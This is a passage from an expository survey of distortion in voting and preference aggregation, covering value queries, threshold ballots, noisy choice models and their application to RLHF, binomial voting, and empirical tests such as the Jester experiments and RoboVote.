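When one alternative is chosen for everyone, asking each voter how much she values her favourite keeps the distortion to at most min(n, m). In the earlier example, 900 voters split evenly between nine projects and all rank a library second. If every voter values her favourite at 1, each project is worth at least 100 and the library is worth between 0 and 900. A rule that picks a project may therefore get only a ninth of the possible welfare, and a rule that picks the library may get none. With m alternatives, the worst-case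 loss on such ballots is at least a factor of m − 1. Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2019), in *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain*, use a similar example with two runners-up to prove that every deterministic rule with one query per agent has a distortion of Ω(m), whichever options it asks about. For unit-sum utilities, they could prove only Ω(√m).

The simplest way to use more queries is to ask every voter about her top λ alternatives and elect the one with the highest reported total. Let T be that total and x the best alternative. The voters who answered a question about x contribute at most T to its welfare. Every other voter values x no more than each of the λ alternatives she was asked about, so x is worth at most 1/λ of the sum of her answers. Those answers belong to the m − 1 other alternatives, none of which has a reported total above T. The distortion is therefore at most

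1 + (m − 1)/λ.

With ten alternatives, the distortion bound is 10 for one query, 5.5 for two and 4 for three. Plurality's bound for ten alternatives was 51, and it assumed unit-sum utilities.

Ebadian and Shah's algorithm has a much better rate for elections too. In each round it picks a committee, rather than letting agents take items, and asks every voter about her favourite member. Each voter is weighted by her previous answer, and the committee has to be approximately stable, which means that the voters who prefer any one outsider to all its members have limited total weight. The first committee has min(n, m) members, and later ones shrink in the same way as k. The distortion is O(min(n, m)^(1/λ)) for any constant λ, which matches a lower bound of order m^(1/λ) when there are at least as many voters as alternatives.

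The constant is large, however, because a perfectly stable committee may not exist, and the Ebadian and Shah proof allows for this with a factor of up to 33. The stated guarantee for two queries is up to 66·√min(n, m), which is lower than the guarantee for one query only if there are more than 4,356 voters and more than 4,356 alternatives. For a ballot of ordinary length, asking about the top few choices has the better guarantee.

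Between these extremes, a rule can search each ranking for a drop in value. With 1,000 alternatives, the rule in the 2019 paper asks each voter for the value of her favourite, then finds the last alternative on her list that is worth at least 1/√1,000 of that, or about 3 per cent. Each question halves the part of the list still to be searched, so ten questions are enough. The rule then values every alternative after the favourite, down to and including that one, at 1/√1,000 of the favourite's value, and everything lower at zero. With 11 questions per voter, its distortion is at most 2√1,000, or about 63. Asking each voter about her top 11 choices instead guarantees only a distortion of at most 92.

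Only the first of the 11 questions needs a numerical answer. The others can be *comparison queries*, such as whether the favourite is worth more than 30 times as much as the alternative in 500th place. When utilities are unrestricted, comparisons can't replace the first question, because multiplying all of a voter's utilities by 1,000 doesn't change her answer to any comparison. But comparisons are enough if each voter's utilities add up to 1, because they show roughly how large each utility is as a share of the favourite's, and the known total then determines the favourite's value. Amanatidis and colleagues use this to achieve constant distortion with order log² m comparisons per voter and no numerical answers.

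### Ticks instead of numbers

Voters can also show how strongly they feel about candidates without ranking them. In a *threshold approval* ballot, each voter ticks every candidate whose utility for her is at least a fixed threshold. With several thresholds, she sorts the candidates into bands, such as "at least a half", "between a tenth and a half" and "below a tenth". Latifian, Nilipour and Voudouris (2026), in *The Distortion of Threshold Approval Multiwinner Voting*, study these ballots for electing a committee when utilities are unit-sum.

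Suppose there are 100 candidates for a single position, and each of n voters ticks every candidate whose value to them meets a threshold of 1/10. Half the time, the rule elects the candidate with the most ticks. Otherwise, it picks a candidate uniformly at random. Let OPT be the best candidate's welfare. The voters who don't tick her contribute less than n/10 in total, and the others contribute at most 1 each, so she has at least OPT − n/10 ticks. The candidate with the most ticks has at least as many, each worth at least 1/10, so her welfare is at least OPT/10 − n/100. The random candidate's expected welfare is n/100, which cancels the subtracted term. Averaging the two cases gives an expected welfare of at least OPT/20.

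The stable lottery rule also guarantees a distortion of at most 20 for 100 alternatives, but it requires every voter to rank all of them. Ticking a list is much less work, provided a voter can judge whether an alternative accounts for a tenth of her total utility.

With t thresholds, the rule replaces each utility by the lower end of its band and, with probability 1/2, elects the best committee for these values. Otherwise it draws a random committee. For m candidates and a committee of k members, the distortion is at most the smaller of 2·m^(1/(t+1)) and 2m/k. Both bounds hold whether voters care about all the members or only about their favourite one. If the committee size is constant, Latifian and colleagues prove that the best possible distortion is Θ(m^(1/(t+1))) for lotteries and Θ(m^(1/t)) for deterministic rules.

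The difference between the two rates comes from the lowest band. If every voter puts every candidate there, a deterministic rule may elect somebody nearly worthless, so it has to set its last threshold at about 1/m or lower. Its t thresholds must then cover the range from 1 down to 1/m, which leaves at least one band whose ends differ by a factor of about m^(1/t). The rule can't distinguish candidates in the same band, so it can lose that factor in welfare. A lottery can use its random draw to handle the smallest utilities, which in effect gives it one more band.

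| Thresholds, 100 candidates, one winner | Deterministic bound | Lottery bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 20 |
| 2 | 28.3 | 9.3 |
| 3 | 11.7 | 6.3 |

### Counting bits

Debmalya Mandal and coauthors asked in 2019 and 2020 how many bits each voter must send to achieve a given distortion if the designer can choose any ballot format, including value queries and thresholds. They don't assume that the rankings are already available. As Ebadian and Shah summarise the results, a distortion of d takes about m/d bits per voter with deterministic questions and about m/d³ with randomised ones, ignoring logarithmic factors.

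For 10,000 alternatives and a distortion of 10, these formulas give 1,000 bits and 10 bits. A complete ranking takes about 118,000 bits, yet the best distortion a deterministic rule can achieve from such rankings is of order m², even with unit-sum utilities. Most of the ranking's bits describe the order of alternatives far down the list, where a voter's utilities can't be large.

The two approaches measure different burdens. Amanatidis and colleagues describe theirs as a limit on mental effort. A short message can still take a lot of thought if it summarises a voter's utilities for many alternatives. Ebadian and Shah regard both approaches as extremes, since one ignores the burden of ranking and the other counts every bit equally. They suggest giving each kind of question a weight, with numbers weighted more heavily than rankings, and looking for the best mechanism within a limit on the total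 weight.

### Marking strong preferences

When distance measures how bad a candidate is for a voter, deterministic rules already achieve a distortion of 3 from rankings alone, so extra information can help less. Abbaszadeh, Ansarifar and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities*, let voters mark strong preferences between adjacent candidates in their rankings. If the parameter α is 1/2, for example, a voter marks a preference when the preferred candidate is at most half as far from her as the next one.

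The marks improve the guarantee only if voters must use them wherever they apply, because a missing mark then shows that the next candidate is less than twice as far away. If marking is voluntary, everybody may leave the marks out, and the best deterministic distortion is still 3.

Abbaszadeh and colleagues generalise a rule with distortion 3 by giving points to several places on each ballot instead of only the top one. They choose the points by solving a zero-sum game in which an opponent picks the place of the best candidate on the ballot. The guarantee depends on how far down the ballots the first marks appear. For α = 1/2, their formula gives a guarantee of 2.5 if every voter's first mark comes directly after her second choice, 2.65 if it comes directly after her third and 2.86 if directly after her fourth. They expect early marks to be common because people often divide candidates into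 a few good ones and a larger group of bad ones.

A long ballot with no marks near the top can still include candidates at very different distances from the voter, because each may be almost twice as far away as the one before. After five unmarked steps, the distance may have grown almost 32-fold. With ten candidates and α = 1/2, no deterministic rule can therefore guarantee a distortion below about 2.88, even when marks are mandatory. But Abbaszadeh and colleagues prove that when marks are voluntary, ignoring those that voters provide can increase the distortion by a factor of at least 2.8, also with ten candidates.

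### Inaccurate and strategic answers

People may not know their utilities, or may not report them honestly. The theory only partly addresses the first problem. Amanatidis and colleagues show that their upper bounds keep the same growth rates if every answer is within a constant factor of the truth. For example, suppose each voter reports between half and twice what her favourite is worth to her. The winner's true total is then at least half of its reported total, and the reported totals add up to at least half of the true ones. The one-query guarantee for m alternatives therefore rises from m to at most 4m.

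With larger errors, one resident of the town can outweigh everyone else, for example by misplacing a decimal point and reporting 10,000 instead of 10. The assumption also requires all agents to report on a common scale, so that their numbers can be compared. Whether people can give such numbers reliably is an empirical question.

The bounds for value queries assume that agents report their true utilities. With unrestricted utilities, however, the rules reward exaggeration without limit, since a resident who reports a utility of a million for her favourite project gets it chosen unless somebody reports more for another.

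A better design can't fully solve this problem, because the earlier limits on truthful mechanisms hold for any number of queries. A truthful deterministic voting rule has unbounded distortion when there are three or more alternatives and utilities are unrestricted, and no truthful matching mechanism can improve on the √n rate. The lower rates with three or more queries therefore depend on honest answers.

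Threshold ballots limit how far a voter can exaggerate, because every tick counts the same, but she may still tick only her favourite to avoid helping its rivals. With mandatory intensity marks, an organiser can't tell whether a voter has left one out, because nobody else can observe her distances. If voters may leave marks out, the guarantee is 3 again. The assumption of honesty is easier to defend where someone can check the answers, for example when an auditor can compare firms' reported expected profits with their accounts.

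## When rankings are noisy or utilities are drawn at random

Besides asking agents for numbers, we can learn how strongly they feel from how consistently they choose. Someone who badly wants a library will vote for it almost every time, while someone who hardly cares may vote either way. If ballots contain errors of this kind, a large set of rankings carries information about intensity as well as order. In a large electorate, the distortion of some rules then depends only on how noisy the choices are, not on the number of alternatives.

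### Choices with errors

In the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952, an agent who values x at u(x) and y at u(y) ranks x above y with probability

σ(β · (u(x) − u(y))), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and β measures how reliably agents choose the better of two options. At β = 5, an agent with a utility gap of 1 picks the better option 99.3 per cent of the time. With a gap of 0.1 she picks it 62.2 per cent of the time, and with a gap of 0.01 only 51.2 per cent. At β = 0 she is equally likely to pick either option, and as β grows the rankings become exact.

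The *Plackett–Luce model* extends this to complete rankings. The agent picks her first choice with probability proportional to e^(βu), then picks her second from the remaining alternatives in the same way, and so on. We get the same probabilities if we add an independent random error from a particular distribution to each utility and rank the results. For any two alternatives, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

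Distortion now compares average utilities in the limit as the number of voters goes to infinity. The worst case still covers all possible utilities, but the errors in the rankings average out.

### What the errors reveal

In the first example with two alternatives, the ballots tied even though half the agents were indifferent and the other half cared only about b. With the same utilities but errors at β = 5, the indifferent agents split evenly and 99.3 per cent of the others vote for b, so b gets about 75 per cent of the vote.

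Because σ is curved, the probability of a vote rises less than proportionally as the utility gap grows. At β = 5, a gap of 0.1 raises the probability 12.2 percentage points above one half, while a gap ten times as large raises it by only 49.3 points. Many weak preferences can therefore outweigh a few strong ones that add up to more utility. If the probability rose in exact proportion to the gap, counting votes would amount to adding utilities, and a large electorate would always find the best alternative.

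Suppose 199 of 1,000 voters value a at 1 and b at 0, while the other 801 value a at 0 and b at 0.1. The expected number of votes is then 500 for each alternative, although a has a welfare of 199 and b has a welfare of about 80.

### The loss that remains

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) extend this example to a lower bound for all voting rules. They replace b with 99 alternatives that all have b's utilities. Every comparison between two alternatives is then a fair coin toss, including those that involve a. If each voter answers only one comparison, no number of answers can reveal which alternative is a. Any rule must pick some alternative with probability at most 1/100, and that alternative may be a. The expected welfare is then at most about 81, so the ratio is at least 2.45.

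With more alternatives and weaker majority preferences, the ratio approaches

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

which is 2.53 at β = 5 and close to β/2 when β is large. The formula compares two slopes of the curve that turns utility gaps into probabilities. The steepest, at a gap of zero, is β/4. The average slope between a gap of 0 and a gap of 1 is σ(β) − 1/2.

The bound applies to every rule only if each voter makes a single comparison. If voters make two or more, a rule could use the correlations between each voter's answers. If each voter in the example compares a with two rivals and makes independent errors, 31 per cent choose a both times, while any other alternative wins both of its comparisons on only 25 per cent of ballots. For data with several comparisons per voter, Gölz and colleagues prove the bound for rules that give an alternative a probability of at most 1/m if it loses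 to every other alternative. Borda, Copeland and maximal lotteries meet this condition, but random dictatorship doesn't.

The maximal lottery, which helped to bring metric distortion below 3, matches the bound exactly for any number of alternatives. Write U(x) for the average utility of x. Because β/4 is the steepest slope and σ(β) − 1/2 the average one, the share of voters who prefer x to y exceeds one half by at most

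(β/4) · U(x) − (σ(β) − 1/2) · U(y).

A maximal lottery gets at least half of the votes, on average, against any fixed alternative, including the best one. Substituting the lottery for x and the best alternative for y therefore gives a value of at least zero, so the best average utility is at most (β/4)/(σ(β) − 1/2) times the lottery's, which matches the lower bound.

Gölz and colleagues suggest judging the size of β by how often a person picks the worst possible option over the best possible one. If this happens in 1 per cent of cases, β is about 4.6 and the guarantee is 2.34.

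### Familiar rules under noise

Borda and Copeland no longer have infinite distortion when rankings are noisy, because an alternative that is worthless to everybody can't beat a valuable one in a large electorate. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, prove that both rules have distortion at most twice the lower bound, whatever the number of alternatives. Gölz and colleagues had shown only that Borda's distortion is at most of order β².

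Let T be the lower bound, and suppose the Copeland winner w loses to the best alternative b. Then w must beat some third alternative y that beats b, since otherwise b would have more wins than w. Against y, an alternative worth nothing to anyone would get a vote share at most (β/4) · U(w) below w's, and so at least 1/2 − (β/4) · U(w), because w gets at least half. The share b gets against y is higher than the worthless alternative's by at least (σ(β) − 1/2) · (U(b) − U(y)), but it is at most half because y beats b. Hence U(b) − U(y) ≤ T · U(w). Since w beats y directly, U(y) ≤ T · U(w) as well, and adding the two inequalities gives U(b) ≤ 2T · U(w).

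The factor of 2 is hard to remove. As β grows, both rules have a distortion close to β on some examples, which is twice β/2. Alipour and Goyal also show that no deterministic rule based on pairwise vote shares rounded to a fixed precision can guarantee a distortion below about 5β/8.

Plurality does much worse because similar alternatives still split the vote. Suppose a million voters choose among 100 alternatives at β = 5. For 20,000 voters, alternative w is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, while the other 980,000 value w at 0 and each of the rest at 1. About 60 per cent of w's supporters rank it first, and it gets roughly 12,060 first places in total. Each other alternative gets about 9,980, so w wins even though any of the others has 49 times its welfare. In general, plurality's distortion is at least the smaller of e^β/2 − 1 and m/2 − 1.

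| | β = 2 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing the worst option over the best | 12% | 0.7% | 0.005% |
| Maximal lottery, worst case | 1.31 | 2.53 | 5.00 |
| Borda and Copeland, upper bound | 2.63 | 5.07 | 10.0 |
| Plurality with 1,000 alternatives, lower bound | 2.7 | 73 | 499 |

Random dictatorship still has a distortion of order m for any fixed β. When the noise is low, the example of the park that every resident ranks second still gives a loss close to the number of projects. Voters' errors cause the loss when the noise is high. Suppose every voter values b at 1 and 9,999 other alternatives at 0. At β = 5, b is the first choice on only 1.5 per cent of ballots, because each of the worthless alternatives could be ranked first by mistake. Random dictatorship therefore loses a factor of 68 in welfare. People with such a clear favourite would probably not miss it 98 times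 in 100, and the figure depends on assuming that the errors for different alternatives are independent.

Plurality Veto, which has the best possible distortion for a deterministic rule under distance costs, also gets worse here as alternatives are added. Its distortion is at least β·ln(m)/6 over a wide range of β. This lower bound exceeds Copeland's guarantee only with more than about 400 alternatives, so it doesn't show that Copeland is better for ordinary ballots.

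Alipour and Goyal argue that adding noise makes distortion results consistent with what voting theorists already thought of these rules. They also point out a weakness in the model, which is that voters respond to differences between utilities while distortion is a ratio. For example, if every voter values b at 0.01 and w at 0, w still gets almost 49 per cent of the vote at β = 5, although electing it would lose all the available welfare.

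### Training language models on people's comparisons

Gölz and colleagues developed their model to study how companies train language models. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people pick the better of two responses to a prompt. Developers then fit a numerical reward to each response, as if all the choices came from one person with Bradley–Terry errors, and train the language model to give responses with high rewards.

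When people disagree, no single person's preferences fit the data. But if the two responses in each comparison are drawn independently from the same pool, the fitted rewards rank the responses by how often each one beats a random opponent from the pool, which is a Borda count. If nothing else constrained the training, the model would learn to give the Borda winner, with a distortion that can be close to β. Direct preference optimisation, a widely used method that skips the separate reward model, has the same distortion in this setting.

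In practice, developers also keep the model close to a *reference model*, usually the version from before this training. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

Σ π(x) · ln(π(x)/π_ref(x)),

where π(x) and π_ref(x) are the probabilities that the new model and the reference model give response x. A limit on this sum stops training from making a response common if the reference model almost never gives it. Distortion then compares the trained model with the best model within the limit.

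With this constraint, the distortion of RLHF can grow as e^Ω(β). In one example, β = 10 and there are three responses, a, b and c. Of every 10,000 users, two value b at 1 and a and c at 0. The remaining 9,998 value c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0. The average utility is then about 0.1 for a and 0.0002 for b.

Suppose almost every comparison in the data involves c, which wins nearly all of them. Response b beats c in about 2.5 of every 10,000 comparisons, mostly because its two supporters reliably choose it. Response a beats c in about 2.2 of every 10,000, with roughly half of these wins coming from the two users who are indifferent between a and c, and the rest from mistakes by the majority. So b gets a slightly higher reward than a.

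Without the constraint, this mistake would do no harm, because c has the highest reward and is also the best response. But suppose the reference model gives a and b equally often and c so rarely that the constraint rules it out. Training can then only shift probability between a and b, and it shifts it to b. The average utility falls to about 0.0002 when it could have been 0.1, a loss of a factor of 500.

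*Nash learning from human feedback* avoids this by treating training as a game between two models. It looks for a model whose responses win, on average, at least half of the comparisons against those of any other model within the limit. No permitted model gives c with noticeable probability, so the outcome depends on the direct comparison between a and b, which a wins 73 per cent of the time. The proof for maximal lotteries also applies here if we take the best permitted model as the rival, so the distortion never exceeds the general lower bound, whatever the reference model and the limit.

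The exponential loss requires a severe mismatch between the data and the reference model. In the example, a and b must each make up fewer than about one in 20,000 of the responses that people compare, although the reference model produces almost nothing else. Such lopsided data would also be a problem for Nash learning, because its guarantee assumes enough comparisons to estimate every pair's result, and fewer than one in 200 million comparisons would be between a and b. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion of RLHF can be when the responses in the data come from the reference model itself.

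RLHF can do even worse if the choice of pairs is not independent. Suppose three equally large groups of users all value a first response at 1/3, while a second response is worth 0 to one group and 0.488 to each of the other two. At β = 5, the second response wins 50.9 per cent of comparisons with the first, although its average utility is lower (0.325 against 0.333). Repeating this step gives a long chain in which each response narrowly beats the one before, while average utility falls towards zero. If almost all comparisons are between neighbours in the chain, the fitted rewards rise along it, and the worst response gets the highest reward. The distortion is then unbounded, even without the constraint.

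Gölz and colleagues see a similar risk for Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting a single Bradley–Terry model to users' choices. The leaderboard showed users new and highly ranked models more often than others, so the pairs they compared were not independent draws. Gölz and colleagues' result shows that such a ranking can depart from users' average utility, but they did not estimate how far this one did.

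### Utilities drawn from a distribution

Another way to avoid the worst case is to keep the rankings exact and treat the utilities as random. Suppose each agent's utility for each alternative is an independent draw from one distribution, and she ranks the alternatives by these utilities. Her k-th ranked alternative then has the k-th largest of her m draws. If k-th place earns points equal to the expected value of that draw, an alternative's total is its expected welfare given the rankings, so the alternative with the most points has the highest expected welfare.

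A *scoring rule* awards a fixed number of points for each place in a ranking. Apesteguia, Ballester and Ferrer (2011), in *On the Justice of Decision Rules*, proved that the rules that maximise expected welfare are scoring rules. Scoring rules are also optimal, with different points, for a group that cares only about its worst-off member or only about its best-off one.

The points that maximize expected welfare depend on the distribution of utilities. If utilities are uniform between 0 and 1, the expected value falls by the same amount from each place to the next, so the optimal rule is Borda. Suppose instead that there are ten alternatives and each is worth 1 to an agent with a probability of 1 per cent and 0 otherwise. First place is then worth 0.096 on average and second place only 0.004, so the optimal rule is close to plurality. If the probability is 99 per cent, the optimal rule depends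 mainly on which alternative each agent ranks last.

Gonczarowski, Kehne and colleagues (2023), in *The Distortion of Binomial Voting Defies Expectation*, look for a rule that works without knowing the distribution of utilities. They fix the rankings, draw utilities that fit them, and average the share of the best possible welfare that the rule achieves. This average, called *expected distortion*, is at most 1, and larger values are better. With two alternatives, majority vote maximises both expected distortion and expected welfare for every distribution, although under worst-case unit-sum utilities it could achieve only a third of the best possible welfare.

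For more alternatives they propose *binomial voting*. An alternative in k-th place gets points in proportion to the probability that at least k of m fair coins land heads. This is also the probability that at least k of an agent's m utilities lie above the median of the distribution, so the points estimate how many voters value each alternative above the median. With ten alternatives the points are

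1023, 1013, 968, 848, 638, 386, 176, 56, 11 and 1.

First place earns barely more points than second, and the largest gaps between consecutive places are in the middle of the ballot. In the example where 900 voters all rank a library second, behind nine projects with 100 supporters each, the library gets 911,700 points. None of the nine projects can get more than 876,700, so the library always wins.

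If utilities lie between 0 and 1 and have median v, binomial voting achieves at least v/2 of the highest possible expected welfare. In expectation, each voter values at least half of the alternatives at v or more. The winner's score is at least average, so its expected welfare is at least n · v/2, and no alternative can have a welfare above n. For a fixed distribution and a large number of voters, almost the same guarantee holds for expected distortion.

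Drawing an alternative at random, without reading the ballots, achieves the same guarantee. The random draw has an expected welfare of n times the mean utility, and the mean of a non-negative distribution is at least half its median. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer binomial voting to a random draw. A better reason is that the rule can be adapted when the designer knows more about the distribution. Gonczarowski and colleagues generalise it to use any known quantiles, such as the quartiles, and with enough quantiles its points approach the optimal ones.

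### What independence rules out

If every utility is drawn independently from one distribution, one alternative can be better than another only by chance. With 10,000 voters, ten alternatives and uniform utilities, every alternative has an average utility within about 0.01 of 0.5. The best is usually only about 1 per cent better than a typical one, so it hardly matters which one wins. Gonczarowski and colleagues name this assumption as their main limitation. Real candidates differ in quality, and a voter whose favourite is a Republican will probably prefer other Republicans to Democrats. The guarantee for binomial voting also covers lopsided rankings, but under the model these arise by chance and are not evidence of the alternatives' quality.

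The noise models allow any pattern of utilities, including parties and candidates whom everyone likes, but they make assumptions about the errors. If a misleading leaflet pushes many indifferent voters towards the same candidate, their errors don't cancel out, and the result looks like a strong preference. Using the same β for everyone also assumes that all voters are equally careful. A voter who reads the ballot closely will choose more consistently than a careless one who has as much at stake, so her preferences would look stronger under the model.

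The most questionable assumption is that people with little at stake choose almost at random. Suppose 1 per cent of a large electorate value x at 1 and the other 99 per cent value y at 0.001. At β = 5, x wins a majority vote with 50.4 per cent, which gives the higher total welfare. But people can see a small stake clearly. If y would save each of the 99 per cent one pound a year, they might all notice and vote for it. Then y would get 99 per cent of the vote, and the loss would be as large as with exact rankings.

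### The lone agent with a strong preference

Even if all these assumptions hold, errors in the rankings can't reveal the strength of a single agent's preference. In the town with 100 residents and 100 projects, suppose one resident values her favourite at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 99 are indifferent. At β = 5, her ballot raises her project's expected share against any rival from 50 to about 50.5 per cent, but chance typically moves a share of 100 votes by five points. Random dictatorship would pick her project 1.6 per cent of the time, so the best achievable welfare would be 63 times the expected welfare.

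This is consistent with the bounds that depend only on β, which hold in the limit of many voters. For n voters, Gölz and colleagues subtract an error of order 1/√n from the guaranteed average utility, ignoring logarithmic factors. The resident's project has an average utility of only 1/n, which is smaller than the error, so the bound guarantees nothing in her case. In a city of a million where 10,000 people share her taste, the same half a percentage point is about 5,000 votes, roughly ten times the typical chance variation, so a small group's strong preference can show up in the totals even though one person's can't.

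A lone agent with a very large utility can also occur when utilities are drawn independently at random, if very large values are rare. Gonczarowski and colleagues give an example with 100 voters and 100 alternatives, where each voter ranks a different alternative first. Each of the 10,000 utilities is 1 with a probability of one in 10,000 and otherwise almost zero. There is a 37 per cent chance that no utility is 1, in which case every choice is equally good. Otherwise, any alternative the rule picks has less than a 2 per cent chance of being valued at 1 by anyone.

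The average share of the best possible welfare in this example is about 38 per cent. If we instead average the loss factor, as in the usual definition of distortion, the result for a deterministic rule grows without limit as the small utilities approach zero. A uniform draw keeps that average at or below 100. Gonczarowski and colleagues chose to average the share partly because the loss factor can have an infinite average even with two voters and two alternatives.

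Rare large utilities can also make the rule that maximises expected welfare perform badly by the other measure. In another of their examples, a voter's first choice occasionally has an enormous value, but the chance that this happens for even one voter in the election is at most 1/n. These rare values still make first places outweigh everything else in expected welfare, so the rule elects an alternative that slightly more than 1/(m − 1) of the voters rank first and the rest rank last. In nearly every draw of the utilities, an alternative that everyone ranks second gives higher welfare by a factor of order m.

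## Losses measured in data, experiments and working mechanisms

When researchers treat people's ratings of jokes as utilities and hold elections between the jokes, common voting rules lose about 1 per cent of the best possible welfare on average. With eight alternatives and unit-sum utilities, plurality can fall short of the best possible welfare by a factor of 33, but only with an unlikely combination of ballots and utilities. It is unclear how far the 1 per cent figure applies to other decisions, because ballots don't contain utilities. Every study has to get them from another source, and the choice of source affects the result.

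### Elections between jokes

The ratings come from Jester, a data set in which more than 60,000 users scored 100 jokes on a continuous scale from −10 to 10. Boutilier and colleagues took the eight jokes with the most ratings and the 50,699 users who had rated all eight. They added 10 to every rating, giving a scale from 0 to 20, and formed groups of 100 users. Each user's ratings determined her ranking of the jokes, and each group elected one joke using its members' rankings.

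They used 100 of the groups to search for the points per rank that gave the highest welfare, which took a computer almost 24 hours. The best points were 0.25 for first place and 0.15 for second, followed by a slow decline to 0.10 for seventh place and 0 for last. On the other 406 groups, this rule, Borda and a rule that elects the alternative with the highest harmonic score each had an average distortion below 1.009 and a maximum of roughly 1.1. The learned rule did slightly worse than Borda because it had adapted to chance features of the 100 groups it was trained on. Giving one point to each of a voter's top three jokes did a little worse still, with an average of 1.0113 and a maximum of about 1.15.

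Adding 10 to every rating lowered these ratios, since distortion depends on where zero is set. The shift doesn't affect the absolute loss, which was also small. For a joke that averages 12 on the shifted scale, a loss of 0.9 per cent is about a tenth of a point.

The set-up also limited how large the losses could be. The scale limits each user's influence to 20 points, and all the groups came from the same pool of users. No user could resemble the resident who gains 1,000 from a project while her neighbours gain 0.01.

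### How much there was to lose

Boutilier and colleagues also drew utilities at random from a uniform distribution, 1,000 times for each combination of numbers of voters and alternatives. Borda's average distortion was well below 1.01 in every case, and its distortion never exceeded 1.1 in any single election. But independent draws make the alternatives nearly equal in quality, so even a random winner has a ratio of only about 1.09 with 100 voters and ten alternatives.

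An older measure takes this into account. In 1977 Robert Weber proposed comparing the winner with a random alternative as well as with the best one:

efficiency = (winner's welfare − random alternative's welfare) / (best welfare − random alternative's welfare), with each term averaged over many elections.

Efficiency is 100 per cent for a perfect rule and 0 for a random draw. If utilities are uniformly distributed and the electorate is large, the efficiency for m alternatives is √(m/(m + 1)) for Borda and √(3m)/(m + 1) for plurality. The table compares these values with approximate distortion ratios for 100 voters.

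| Alternatives | Ratio: random draw | Ratio: plurality | Ratio: Borda | Efficiency: plurality | Efficiency: Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.03 | 1.006 | 1.006 | 82% | 82% |
| 5 | 1.07 | 1.02 | 1.006 | 65% | 91% |
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.04 | 1.004 | 50% | 95% |

With ten alternatives, plurality loses only about 4 per cent of the best possible welfare, but it misses half of what a group could gain by voting instead of drawing lots. Borda gets nearly all of that gain. A low average distortion is therefore weak evidence that a rule works well unless we also know how drawing lots performs on the same data.

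In the 1980s Samuel Merrill extended Weber's approach to spatial models, in which voters prefer candidates close to their own position. He simulated elections with 25 to 201 voters and two to ten candidates. Efficiency was lowest under plurality and rose roughly in order through runoff, instant runoff, approval and Borda. In 2025 Wesley Holliday and Eric Pacuit compared 36 voting methods in a spatial model with 15 parameters. Welfare was highest under Borda and the methods that elect any candidate who beats each rival by a majority, and significantly lower under plurality and instant runoff. The ranking reverses for worst-case distortion under unit-sum utilities, which has a finite bound for plurality but none for Borda or Copeland.

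The simulation results also depend on whether the model lets voters differ in how much they care about the outcome. Majority vote between two candidates has an efficiency of 82 per cent in Weber's model and 100 per cent in Merrill's. Weber's voters have different stakes, which majority vote ignores. Merrill normalised each voter's utilities before adding them up, which makes majority vote optimal with two candidates.

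### Rules designed for the worst case

For any set of ballots, a computer can find the winner with the lowest worst-case distortion. Caragiannis, Nath and colleagues (2017), in *Subset Selection Via Implicit Utilitarian Voting*, tested how well such winners do on average. They also tested a rule that minimises *regret*, the largest possible difference in welfare per voter between the best choice and the winner.

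With unit-sum utilities, a single formula covers both rules. For a possible winner w and a rival x, take the voters who prefer x to w and add up 1 divided by the rank each of them gives x. Each such voter may split her utility equally among the alternatives from her favourite down to x, which gives x that much and w nothing. Let L be the largest such sum over all rivals, and let P be the number of voters who rank w first. These voters may be indifferent among all m alternatives, so w may be worth as little as P/m. The worst cases for n voters are then

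regret = L/n and distortion = 1 + m·L/P.

The two rules disagree about the library that 900 voters rank second, behind nine projects with 100 supporters each. If the library wins, only a project's 100 supporters prefer that project to it, so the regret is 100/900, or 0.11. If a project wins, the other 800 voters prefer the library, and each can value a second choice at up to 1/2, so the regret is 400/900, or 0.44. Minimising regret therefore selects the library. Minimising distortion selects a project, with a distortion of 41, because the library's distortion is infinite when no voter ranks it first (P = 0).

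Caragiannis and colleagues compared both rules with nine common ones, including plurality, Borda, Copeland and instant runoff. In each election, eight voters chose between one and four of ten alternatives, and each voter's utility was her value for her favourite among those chosen. They ran 10,000 elections for each setting with four sources of preferences:

- utilities drawn uniformly at random from all those that add up to 1
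- Jester ratings from more than 50,000 users
- rankings of 100 kinds of sushi by 5,000 people
- rankings of 11 T-shirt designs by 30 people.

The average distortions in the charts of Caragiannis and colleagues lie between 1 and about 1.25, whereas plurality could lose a factor of 41 with eight voters, ten alternatives and one winner. They were surprised to find that the regret rule had lower average distortion than the distortion rule in every experiment. The regret rule also beat all nine common rules, except when a single joke was chosen from the Jester data. Borda did well only when choosing one alternative, while plurality and instant runoff did well only when choosing several.

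The sushi and T-shirt data contain rankings but no utilities, so the researchers drew utilities at random from all the unit-sum ones that fit the rankings. This assumes that all such utilities are equally likely, which favours compromise candidates. With ten alternatives, a voter's first choice is then worth 0.293 on average and her second 0.193. Only about 2 per cent of voters value their favourite at more than half of their total utility, and about one in 100 million at more than nine tenths. The utilities that make Borda's distortion infinite therefore almost never occur. Under the same assumption, the library would be worth about 174 on average and no other project more than about 144, so the regret rule's choice would be the right one. Neither the assumption nor the conclusion holds if nine clubs compete for one grant that is useless to the losers.

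In November 2016, some of the researchers launched RoboVote, a free website where groups, such as friends choosing a film, vote by ranking the options. It uses the regret rule when a group wants to select several options. Finding the best set is computationally hard in general, but the designers expected most groups to have few voters and few options. The site explains its choice by stating a guarantee, for example that the winners are within 0.2 of the best possible total on a scale where the values all voters place on all options add up to 1. This guarantee is derived from the rankings and the unit-sum assumption, not from measurements of how satisfied the groups were.

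### The worst case for one set of ballots

An election's ballots often rule out the overall worst case. Suppose 60 of 100 voters rank the winner first among ten alternatives. Even if the other 40 all have the same favourite, the formula gives a distortion of 1 + 10 × 40/60, or about 7.7, compared with plurality's overall worst case of 51. An organiser can report such a figure after any vote without guessing which utilities are typical.

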